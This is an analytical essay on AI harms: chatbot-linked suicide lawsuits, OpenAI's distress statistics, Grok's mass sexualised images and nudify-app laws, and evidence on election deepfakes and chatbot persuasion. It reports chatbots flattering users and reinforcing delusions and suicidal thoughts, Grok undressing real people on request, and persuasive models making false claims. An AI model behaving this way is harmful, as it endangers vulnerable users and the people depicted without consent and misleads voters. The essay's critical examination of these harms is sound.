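Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, suing Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died. She alleged that the app had caused his death and cited design failures such as missing age checks and tools for reporting problems. The companies replied that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had only invested in Character.AI and provided services to it.

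In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of the dockets, Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. She was not ready to decide that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so the evidence was never tested at trial. Garcia ended the case for good on 15 October 2026, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy.

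Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that OpenAI chose features that made him depend on ChatGPT, including its memory, humanlike manner and constant validation, and that it cut safety testing short to release GPT-4o ahead of a Google product. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about self-harm to keep people engaged. The case, Raine v. OpenAI, is ongoing.

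OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer, it said that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and to "unforeseeable" use. It is hard to accept that the use was unforeseeable, because three weeks after Adam died, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and that it needed to treat this use with great care. The point about earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger, because the Raines have to show that the chatbot made a difference.

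At the end of January 2026, a judge joined Raine to about a dozen similar cases so that one court could deal with the issues they share, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. Lawyers have since filed more cases, including one for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to a reporter for KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* in December 2026. In a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself, a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause the claim.

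State governments have taken up the business-model argument more directly. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. But Bernard and Hendrix note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human feeling as evidence that the company was trying to increase engagement and build dependency. The states made similar claims against Meta over social media, and Meta settled in August.

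By late October 2026, Moen had found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. The allegations may turn out to be right, but neither a settlement nor a ruling that a case can continue establishes them.

### What OpenAI's numbers mean

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated what percentage of ChatGPT users showed signs of serious distress (*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The third column shows each percentage multiplied by 800 million.

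| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The estimates are also uncertain because the signs are so rare. If a detector wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, it would add 400,000 people to the count, which is not far below OpenAI's whole figure for psychosis and mania. Conversations that the detector missed would instead make the estimate too low.

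Even perfect counts would not show that ChatGPT had caused the distress. Many people are in a bad state before they open the app, and some open it for that reason. Surveys find that about one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them. The figure for attachment is a little different, because people could not become attached to ChatGPT if it did not exist. But a lonely person may become attached to whatever is available, and we cannot tell from the count whether they would otherwise have had friends or been alone.

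To learn about causes, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot, or follow the same people before and after a change to it. OpenAI made such a change when it worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common, but this measures the chatbot's behaviour and doesn't show whether the better replies helped the people who received them.

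### Does using a chatbot make people ill?

The largest early randomised trial of everyday chatbot use supports a cautious answer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. The differences between the groups they did assign were small and mixed. People assigned personal conversations, for example, were slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than those assigned open-ended ones. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether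 having one was better or worse than having none.

A trial of this size would also provide little evidence about psychosis, because four weeks with 981 mostly healthy people would produce few cases or none, so psychiatrists have had to rely on patients' records. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed the chatbot encouraging the belief. She had also been taking prescribed stimulants and sleeping very little, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital but relapsed three months later, after stopping her antipsychotic medicine, resuming the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots intensively. The logs are good evidence that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, but they cannot establish whether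 she would have become ill without it.

In *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) looked for such cases more systematically by searching the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 people whom chatbot use might have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions. The true number could be much higher, since doctors who never ask about chatbots will have nothing to record. However, a note that a patient's delusions involved ChatGPT may mean only that ChatGPT was a subject of the delusions, as television and radio have been for other patients.

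Chatbots can also help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built for therapy. The researchers gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and put another 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms among Therabot's users had fallen by 51% on average and anxiety symptoms by 31%, and both had improved more than in the waiting group. Some of the benefit may have come from receiving any kind of attention. Researchers also monitored the conversations, which nobody does for most people who confide in ChatGPT.

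Together, the studies make it likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but they don't establish how often. The evidence on suicide is even weaker and comes mostly from lawsuits. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues show that flattery makes people more willing to return to a chatbot, but not that they become dependent on it and can't stop.

### A few tragedies among 800 million users

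The blogger etbe argues in *Bad Criticism of LLMs (not AI)* that deaths involving chatbots get far too much attention. Wikipedia listed 16 of them between 2023 and February 2026. He says school seems to be a much bigger factor in children's suicides. Among American children, the suicide rate is 2.3 per 100,000 a year in July, when schools are closed, and 3.9 on Mondays in January or November. He would rather governments work on causes that operate every day.

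A collection of disturbing chatbot conversations with people who later killed themselves cannot show that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Worldwide, about nine in every 100,000 people kill themselves each year. At that rate, about 72,000 out of 800 million people would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people will have talked to ChatGPT in their last weeks, and a few of their conversations will look terrible to a journalist or lawyer.

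But the same arithmetic makes it difficult to say that chatbots do little harm. If they raised the rate by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, but nobody would notice a change of that size, up or down, in national statistics. The list of 16 contains only cases that reached the news, so it could easily be too short, though it could also include people who would have died anyway.

The objection that schools do more damage than chatbots works against the claim that chatbots are a leading cause of suicide, which the numbers don't support. It hardly matters when a critic says that a company should repair a fault it knows about, just as a carmaker should fix a faulty seat belt even though smoking kills more people.

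The strength of this reply depends on whether the repair is cheap and whether it works. OpenAI's figures suggest that substantial improvement was possible. In a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated scoring rated 77% of responses from the previous version of GPT-5 acceptable, compared with 91% from the new one. In conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the model would have done better in ordinary use. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer bad responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

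The repair has drawbacks, because a chatbot that treats every sad remark as an emergency would annoy people and might drive away someone who had nobody else to talk to. But a company of OpenAI's size could easily have afforded to test for sycophancy before release, and it could easily have taken its own testers more seriously. The rarity of the harm is a poor defence for not doing so.

### How much does the business model explain?

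The business model explains why chatbots flatter users better than it explains why some users become ill. A company that wants approval and daily visits has an ongoing reason to prefer an agreeable chatbot. It does not need anyone to become psychotic, and a user in hospital or a lawsuit from his family is bad for business. The serious harm is therefore a by-product of the chatbot's agreeableness, but because agreeableness helps sell the product, a company will be tempted to correct it less than it should.

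Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the same month OpenAI published its improved safety figures, the head of ChatGPT told staff that they faced severe competition and that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is the most direct evidence that safety and growth had come into conflict. However, OpenAI had already released the safer version, and a growth target does not show that the company made the chatbot more dangerous to meet it.

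In late 2025, after families had sued and regulators had begun to take an interest, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, which had been the app's main attraction. This is roughly what the business-model explanation predicts. The company could remove the feature, but it took outside pressure to make the change worth the loss of users and engagement.

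Some harm would probably remain even if nobody made money from engagement. In a case reported in Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, a North Carolina couple allege that Google's Gemini drew their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession on her school laptop. Schools do not pay Google to keep children talking. If the parents are right, the cause may lie in how developers train chatbots in general, or in a careless decision to give this one to children. A nonprofit that trained its chatbot on users' thumbs-up ratings could make the same mistake, and its chatbot would need the same tests before release as a company's.

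## Is non-consensual sexual imagery user misuse or a product failure?

Hardly anyone defends a man who makes a fake nude picture of a colleague, but critics disagree about whether the company that supplied the software is more like a camera maker or the seller of a faulty product. The biggest case so far took place in public over about two weeks, so we have good evidence of what the company did and when.

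### Grok in December 2025 and January 2026

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has an account. Users could ask the account to alter a photo, and it posted the result publicly. X introduced this feature in late December 2025, according to *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026). People soon began asking Grok to undress women and children in real photos or put them in bikinis.

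On 31 December Musk shared Grok pictures of himself in a bikini and of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Requests then rose sharply. The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 that it made in the nine days before Musk's posts. "Immediately delete this," one woman wrote on 5 January about a sexualised picture of herself. The next day X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

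On 8 January X limited image requests on the platform to paying subscribers, and the number of images dropped sharply. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates the change to 9 January and says X had merely turned the problem into a premium feature. On 14 January X said that nobody could ask Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The account then ignored most such requests, although it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

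By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigating whether the images broke their laws. The European Union opened inquiries under its rules on online platforms and personal data. A group of 28 women's organisations and other campaigners asked Apple and Google to act. Both companies kept Grok in their app stores, though they had removed similar tools from other developers.

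### What the two estimates counted

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that Musk sued unsuccessfully in 2023, each estimated how many of the images were sexual.

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| All images from Grok | 4.4 million in 9 days | 4.6 million in 11 days |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
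| Method | Two AI models, with people checking a selection | AI-assisted classification |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women and children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% (12,995 images) |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The Times set out to be conservative, while the center used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear. This probably explains much of the gap. Sampling error explains almost none of it, because a sample of 20,000 would put the center's total within about 30,000 of the true figure if the classifications were correct.

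Chance matters more for the center's estimate of images of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the center found 101 likely children in its sample and extrapolated to 23,338. With so few cases, the true number could easily be between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if nobody misjudged an age.

Neither total is a count of victims, because one woman might appear in hundreds of images. The center also did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate edited photos of real people from images Grok generated from text. Nor could it tell who had consented. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would have met its definition.

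Still, the number of real victims must have been large. The center's examples include a schoolgirl's selfie edited to show her in a bikini, which X was still displaying on 15 January. Conger and colleagues compare the episode with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. If only one in ten of the images in the Times's lower estimate showed a real woman who had not consented, Grok would have made 180,000 such images in nine days.

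### Did the users do this, or did X?

Marsh notes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blamed its users' prompts. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated systems. xAI has since begun suing people it alleges got around Grok's blocks to make sexual images of others without their consent.

There is a reasonable case for blaming users. Grok undressed people in images only when users asked it to, and the same feature has harmless uses, such as adding a hat to a friend's photo. People could make fake nudes with Photoshop for years, and few blamed Adobe. Some of those responsible are children. Researchers quoted by Biometric Update found young people using generative AI to make these images as a joke, for revenge or for blackmail, and called for schools to teach them about the effects of this abuse, which a company cannot do by adding a filter.

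But Photoshop takes some skill and doesn't publish the result to a huge audience. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". X chose to give Grok all three. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor, also treats this as a design problem. The University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* reports his advice that the feature "predictably" sexualised minors, and that EU law allows regulators to order a platform to change such a feature or switch it off.

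The danger was foreseeable, because software for undressing women had been notorious for years. Seck and Maier argue that X had a legal duty to assess the risks before it launched the feature, and that the flood of images makes it more than likely that X did not do so in good faith. The flood alone is weak evidence of bad faith, since an honest assessment can be wrong. X's later changes do suggest that it could have prevented much of the harm. Within two weeks of Musk's posts, the company had made the account refuse most requests for bikinis, and people could still use Grok to edit pictures.

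The users are still responsible for what they did. "Misuse" describes their actions fairly well, but, as in the earlier examples, the word covers only the last person to act before the harm.

### Apps built to undress people

The misuse description does not fit "nudify" apps at all, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. A customer who makes a fake nude of his neighbour is using the product as its maker intended. Marsh found an account on X that promoted these tools by asking readers, in Russian, whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbour or "a girl you know" without clothes.

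The apps make money from the abuse by selling monthly subscriptions or coins that buy images, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Some can now turn a single photo into a short sexual video. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the ten most popular sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, citing an analysis for Green members of the European Parliament. A year earlier, Indicator had counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites. The two lists may differ, so these figures don't prove that traffic almost quadrupled, and they count visits rather than images made.

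General image generators are harder to judge. Hugging Face lets people publish small web apps that run AI models. The research group AI Forensics tested some of the image-editing apps and found that most could make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. According to The Next Web, only 3% of the apps in the audit checked their own output. One app that could make such pictures had never been advertised for adult use. Hugging Face forbids this imagery but did little to enforce the rule.

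Here one group may have trained the model, an unrelated person may have built the app, and Hugging Face runs it. Each can say that someone else should have added the safeguard. The publisher of a general editing model may not have wanted anyone to use it to undress people, so "misuse" is a fairer description than it would be for a nudify app. But after years of such pictures, nobody in the business can plausibly claim to be surprised by this use.

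### How the law has moved from users towards makers

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 deals mainly with people who share images. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or AI-made. Since May 2026, four months after the Grok surge, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

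The Act does not ban nudify apps or require image generators to refuse any request. A man who makes a fake nude and keeps it to himself has not broken the Act. It is also hard to apply to Grok, because a user asked for each picture and the company's own account published it.

Minnesota's law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, targets toolmakers. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. It also bans advertising for such tools (Stan, *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*, 2026). Penalties run up to $500,000 per violation and fund services for victims of sexual assault and abuse. Victims can also sue. Only one state legislator declined to support the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification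 Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

xAI sued on 27 July, calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". American courts are suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content, and a law is overbroad if it catches a lot of lawful speech along with the unlawful kind. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported.

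Minnesota cannot enforce its ban on nudification apps for now, according to the latest reported ruling. Reports seem to conflict because a lower court had earlier allowed enforcement. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026), mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch's case summary, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold until it decides the appeal (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, so neither court has yet explained whether the First Amendment protects these tools.

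The EU has also put most of the responsibility on makers. The backlash over Grok led it to amend its AI Act, and the new ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company may not supply an AI system in either of two situations:

- The system's purpose is to make realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material.
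- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent it.

Nudify apps fall under the first rule, and a general image generator can fall under the second. A company has to consider foreseeable misuse when it chooses its safeguards, so it can no longer answer a complaint just by blaming the user. The regulation does not require perfect safeguards, which is sensible because no known safeguard stops every such image, as Seck and Maier point out. Suitable measures include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse.

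The ban also forbids using an AI system to make the prohibited material, but it does little about individual users because the AI Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Using AI to undress a colleague in a photo for personal amusement is therefore a matter for criminal law. Seck and Maier note that, from 2027, an EU directive will make it a crime in every member state to produce such images and then make them public.

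The ban does not cover realistic, partly nude pictures of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. This gap is strange given the ban's origins, because many of Grok's bikini pictures would have been legal under it, as Seck and Maier warned in March, when the ban was still a proposal. A wider ban would have had to separate abusive bikini pictures from swimwear adverts, which might be hard to do with a filter. But a woman may be just as humiliated by a bikini picture as by one the ban covers.

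Enforcement has barely begun. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has herself been a target of deepfakes. One day is too short a test, but Soares (2026) had already reported in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, calls the new rules rushed in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) and objects that European companies can still export AI systems that are illegal in the EU.

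Fines may not deter the operators of the smallest sites. The maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that large companies face the higher of the two and small and medium-sized ones the lower. A nudify site with sales of €2 million a year would risk a fine of at most €140,000. Its business might suffer more if customers could not find it. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that officials have asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop these apps from spreading.

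### Why lists of AI risks can miss it

Readers of a general list of AI risks may not notice this harm. The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first published in 2024, collects hundreds of risks from other lists and sorts them into seven domains. None of the domains or their subdivisions is named after sexual abuse. The repository lists making humiliating or sexual images as an example under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", in the domain for malicious actors. It lists child sexual abuse material as an example under "Exposure to toxic content", a category about what AI systems show to their users.

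The MIT researchers sorted risks largely by how the harm comes about. They put non-consensual sexual imagery under malicious actors, which in effect describes it as user misuse. A regulator searching their list for badly designed products could easily miss it.

Other lists include only risks above a certain size. Under the EU's code of practice, companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Seck and Maier note that the companies can decide for themselves whether to include non-consensual sexual images. A rule like this gives priority to disasters that could hurt many people at once. Sexual images usually hurt people one at a time, so even a million cases may never look like a disaster. When a list does mention deepfakes, readers may think of fake videos of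 politicians before they think of sexual images.

A harm is also easy to leave out when nobody can measure it. In June 2025, AlgorithmWatch asked X for data to help it find posts promoting nudify tools. X refused, saying the group had not shown that its research concerned a systemic risk in the EU, a reason X has given many other researchers. The European Commission later fined X €120 million, partly for keeping public data from researchers.

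### The feminist argument

Many feminists see the low ranking of this harm as part of an old habit of treating the abuse of women as a private matter. In 2017 the British law professors Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley proposed the term "image-based sexual abuse" to replace phrases such as "revenge porn", which imply that the victim provoked someone and that the images are a kind of entertainment. Scholars who use the term often draw on the sociologist Liz Kelly, who argued in 1988 that sexual violence is a continuum. Street harassment and rape are very different acts, but both can teach women that men may use their bodies without asking.

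On this view, the wrong lies in the lack of consent, however much skin the picture shows. Tech Policy Press describes Laura, a sex worker who was used to posting lewd photos of herself. She felt sick when she found a fake picture of herself kissing a celebrity, because she had lost control over her image. The EU's ban would probably not cover that picture, since it shows no intimate parts.

One of the two main feminist arguments for making the harm central is that sexual abuse was the main use of deepfake technology almost from the start. The security company Deeptrace found in 2019 that 96% of the deepfake videos it could find online were non-consensual pornography, overwhelmingly of women. It would be odd to call nearly all of a tool's use a side effect. But this argument applies much better to the face-swapping software of 2019 than to today's general AI models, which people mostly use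 for other things.

Second, the images may push women out of public life. Grok's users targeted Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, and Kamala Harris, as well as women with no public role. A woman who expects this treatment may post fewer photos or decide not to run for office. This is plausible, but the counts of Grok's images don't measure how often it happens.

Officials have accepted part of the feminist argument. The EU regulation describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, calls it a form of gender-based violence. That makes it a serious wrong, but doesn't settle whether critics of AI should put it ahead of others. The feminist case is weakest on the scale of the harm, because nobody has a good count of the victims and some other AI harms could kill people.

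The case is much stronger as a claim about what companies can change. Stricter safeguards might block legal images, and Seck and Maier warn that consent checks could expose sex workers to new invasions of privacy. But a company can stop its tool from undressing strangers without giving up image editing, and X largely did this on its own platform in two weeks once governments began to investigate.

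## Does the evidence justify putting election manipulation first?

Critics who warn about AI and elections may mean any of three problems. Someone can use AI to make a deepfake of a candidate. A chatbot can change some voters' minds by arguing with them. A chatbot can also give a voter the wrong registration deadline, which isn't manipulation but may keep her from voting. Deepfakes come from people who want to deceive, persuasion depends on how somebody trains and instructs a model, and wrong answers are product faults. Evidence about one of these problems is of little use in judging the others, so a critic who wants to put elections first has to say which one she means.

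### Deepfakes in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* reported that warnings about humanity's survival had drawn attention away from a risk many experts thought was more imminent, a "near-certain rise in misinformation". In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum called false information the world's most severe short-term risk.

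A few researchers disagreed at the time. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) responded to fears that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and more personal. They argued that the internet already held far more false material than anyone could read, so a larger supply would matter little unless more people wanted it. Better quality might not make it more convincing, because a rough phone video can look more authentic than a polished one. The Oxford Internet Institute, where Simon worked, summarised the evidence on personalised messages as showing that targeting has little effect on most people, who don't pay attention to the messages in the first place.

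The 2024 elections mostly went as the sceptics expected. The best-known American case was a January robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury later acquitted him. Nobody repeated the trick on that scale. AI also did little to spread two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

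In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 uses of AI in that year's elections worldwide. About half were not deceptive. The deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI, for example by hiring an actor or editing a real clip. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that asking why people want misinformation was more useful than asking how others produce it. In *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, Schneier agreed and added that people often share such content to show which side they are on.

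The review could include only cases that journalists had found, so it may have missed fakes that spread through private messages. Someone who could have hired an actor instead of using AI might not have bothered. Low cost matters more when an operation needs a lot of material. In October 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false news stories for real outlets to publish.

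*Generative Propaganda* (2025) suggests another explanation for the quiet year. It found that influencers and political consultants tended to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because a deceptive attack could damage their reputation or land them in court. If that is why deepfakes were scarce, they could become common as soon as campaigns stopped worrying about those consequences.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

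A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook. It imitated the national broadcaster, RTÉ, and showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Anyone who believed it had a reason to stay at home or vote for someone else. Connolly called it a disgraceful attempt to mislead voters, and Meta removed it. She won with about 63% of first-preference votes.

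The fake was well designed because it made a simple claim and left little time for a correction. But Connolly could easily refute it by saying that she was still running. She also led by such a wide margin that even a very successful fake would probably not have changed the winner.

American campaigns used AI much more in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 advertisements containing AI-generated material before the midterms, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). They were worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, and the project thought the 2026 figure was almost certainly too low. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America". Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake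 campaign ads* (2026) reports that most of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI.

Campaigns do seem to have become less worried about their reputations, but it is less clear that they gained anything from deepfakes. James Talarico, a Texas Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won his Senate race, and Republicans, whose side used deepfakes heavily, lost up and down the ballot. The title of Javaid's (2026) NPR report states its conclusion: *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Republican strategists told her that campaigns were still learning to use AI and had many things left to try.

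The results alone can't prove that the advertisements had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and a party having a bad year will lose many races whatever its advertisements look like. But the results are good evidence against the prediction that cheap fakes would overwhelm other influences on voters. Deepfakes of politicians have also turned out to be a smaller part of the deepfake problem than sexual deepfakes.

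### How well can a chatbot persuade?

The evidence on persuasion comes from experiments, and the two most prominent appeared in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults for one of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

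The average conversation moved people about 9 points further than the control group. In a separate comparison, talking with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message the same model had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

The experiment supports the sceptics on one point, since telling the models about the person they were talking to increased the shift in opinion by less than half a point on average. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence helped more. With that instruction they shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible.

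Training also made chatbots more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues built a second model to predict which of a dozen possible replies would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose the chatbot's replies. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist would not need a large AI company's help to do the same.

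The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking software, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 19% of the models' claims as inaccurate. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points. It would make 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them would be wrong.

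Conversations with more claims changed more minds, but the inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims so fast. As with sycophancy, a developer could aim only to build a chatbot that people find convincing and still end up with one that misleads them.

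The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025, published in Nature), dealt with real candidates. The researchers ran experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States (about 2,300 participants) and the 2025 elections in Canada (about 1,500) and Poland (about 2,100). They randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

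In the United States, the chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift was about four times what earlier studies had measured for ordinary political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. Here too the chatbots relied on facts and evidence, and in all three countries those that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

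David Rand, who worked on both studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the models persuade because they produce factual claims and are "just good clear explainers". Before a school board election, he gave one an hour-long video of a candidates' forum and asked who best matched his views. The harm is hard to separate from the benefit, because the clear explanations voters want also persuade them.

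### Why this need not change an election

The participants were taking a paid survey. Most British participants talked for longer than they had to, about nine minutes on average, but they had not sought out the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their results, since nobody knows how many people would choose to have a long argument about politics with a machine.

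Suppose a campaign persuaded 200 out of every 10,000 voters to talk to its chatbot. If a 4-point shift meant that 4% of them changed their vote, which is a generous assumption, the campaign would win over 8 people. If 40% of the effect lasted until polling day a month later, about 3 would remain. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin would change by about 6 votes in 10,000. That would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won by 537 votes out of nearly six million, but very few large elections are that close, and the other side would probably have a chatbot too.

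The smaller shifts in the United States are another reason for caution. Americans had heard about Trump for years, and voters who already know a candidate well have less to learn from a chatbot. A chatbot might be more persuasive in a local election or a referendum on an unfamiliar subject.

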